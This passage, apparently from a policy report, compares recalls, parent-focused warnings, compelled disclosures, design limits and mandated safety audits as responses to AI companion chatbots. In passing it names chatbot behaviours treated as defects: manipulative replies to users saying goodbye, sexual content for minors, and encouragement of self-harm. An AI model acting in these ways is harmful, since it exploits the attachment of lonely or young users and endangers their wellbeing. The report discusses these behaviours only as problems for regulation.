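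People who favor a recall and people who favor public advice can agree on the evidence and still disagree, because they have different harms in mind. In the trials, a few weeks with a chatbot did the average adult little or no harm. On that evidence, a recall would take away something many people enjoy, and advice for the few who struggle looks more proportionate. But regulators will recall a crib that traps a handful of infants even if thousands of others sleep in it safely. The same reasoning applies to AI companions if they have contributed to even a few suicides, but the court cases that might have settled whether they did ended without an answer.

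A recall also assumes a defect that the company can fix. Manipulative replies to a goodbye fit that description well, because the Flourish app works without them. Sexual content for minors and encouragement of self-harm fit too. Warmth is a harder case, because it both comforts people and makes them attached. Suddenly taking a product away could also hurt the people who depend on it most, but a regulator could order a chatbot company to change the model and keep the service running.

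The argument for informing parents is strongest for young children, whose devices a parent controls. It is weaker for teenagers who have told nobody that they confide in a chatbot, and informing parents does nothing for lonely adults. Better-informed parents may also talk to their children without influencing them, as happened during the anti-drug campaign. Rules would protect users whom no campaign reaches, but people can avoid them by switching to a service in another country or running an open model at home.

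American free-speech law complicates both approaches. The Congressional Research Service explains that courts may apply a lenient test to a law that makes a company disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its product, and a much stricter one to other compelled messages. "This chatbot is AI, not human" should pass the lenient test. A warning that companions can damage relationships is more open to challenge, because the evidence is disputed. The AI disclosure is therefore easier for lawmakers to require, but it had no measurable effect when Ibrahim and colleagues tried it. Some courts have held that limits on design features don't restrict speech, which may make a nightly time limit easier to defend than a strongly worded label. A government that runs its own advertisements avoids the problem, since it isn't forcing a company to say anything.

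Another option is to require companies to show that their chatbots are safe, without specifying how. The *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026), from Senator Curtis's office, describes a bill that would require AI chatbot providers to undergo independent child safety audits every year. The FTC could fine them up to $1,000 per user violation when safeguards fail, and up to $10,000 for certain willful violations. If a court counted each of the 2.1 million minors' accounts at Character.AI as one violation, the lower fine could reach $2.1 billion, more than sixty times what the winning bidder offered for the app. A regulator is unlikely to collect that much, but even a small chance of such a fine would give a company a reason to fix its chatbot before an audit.
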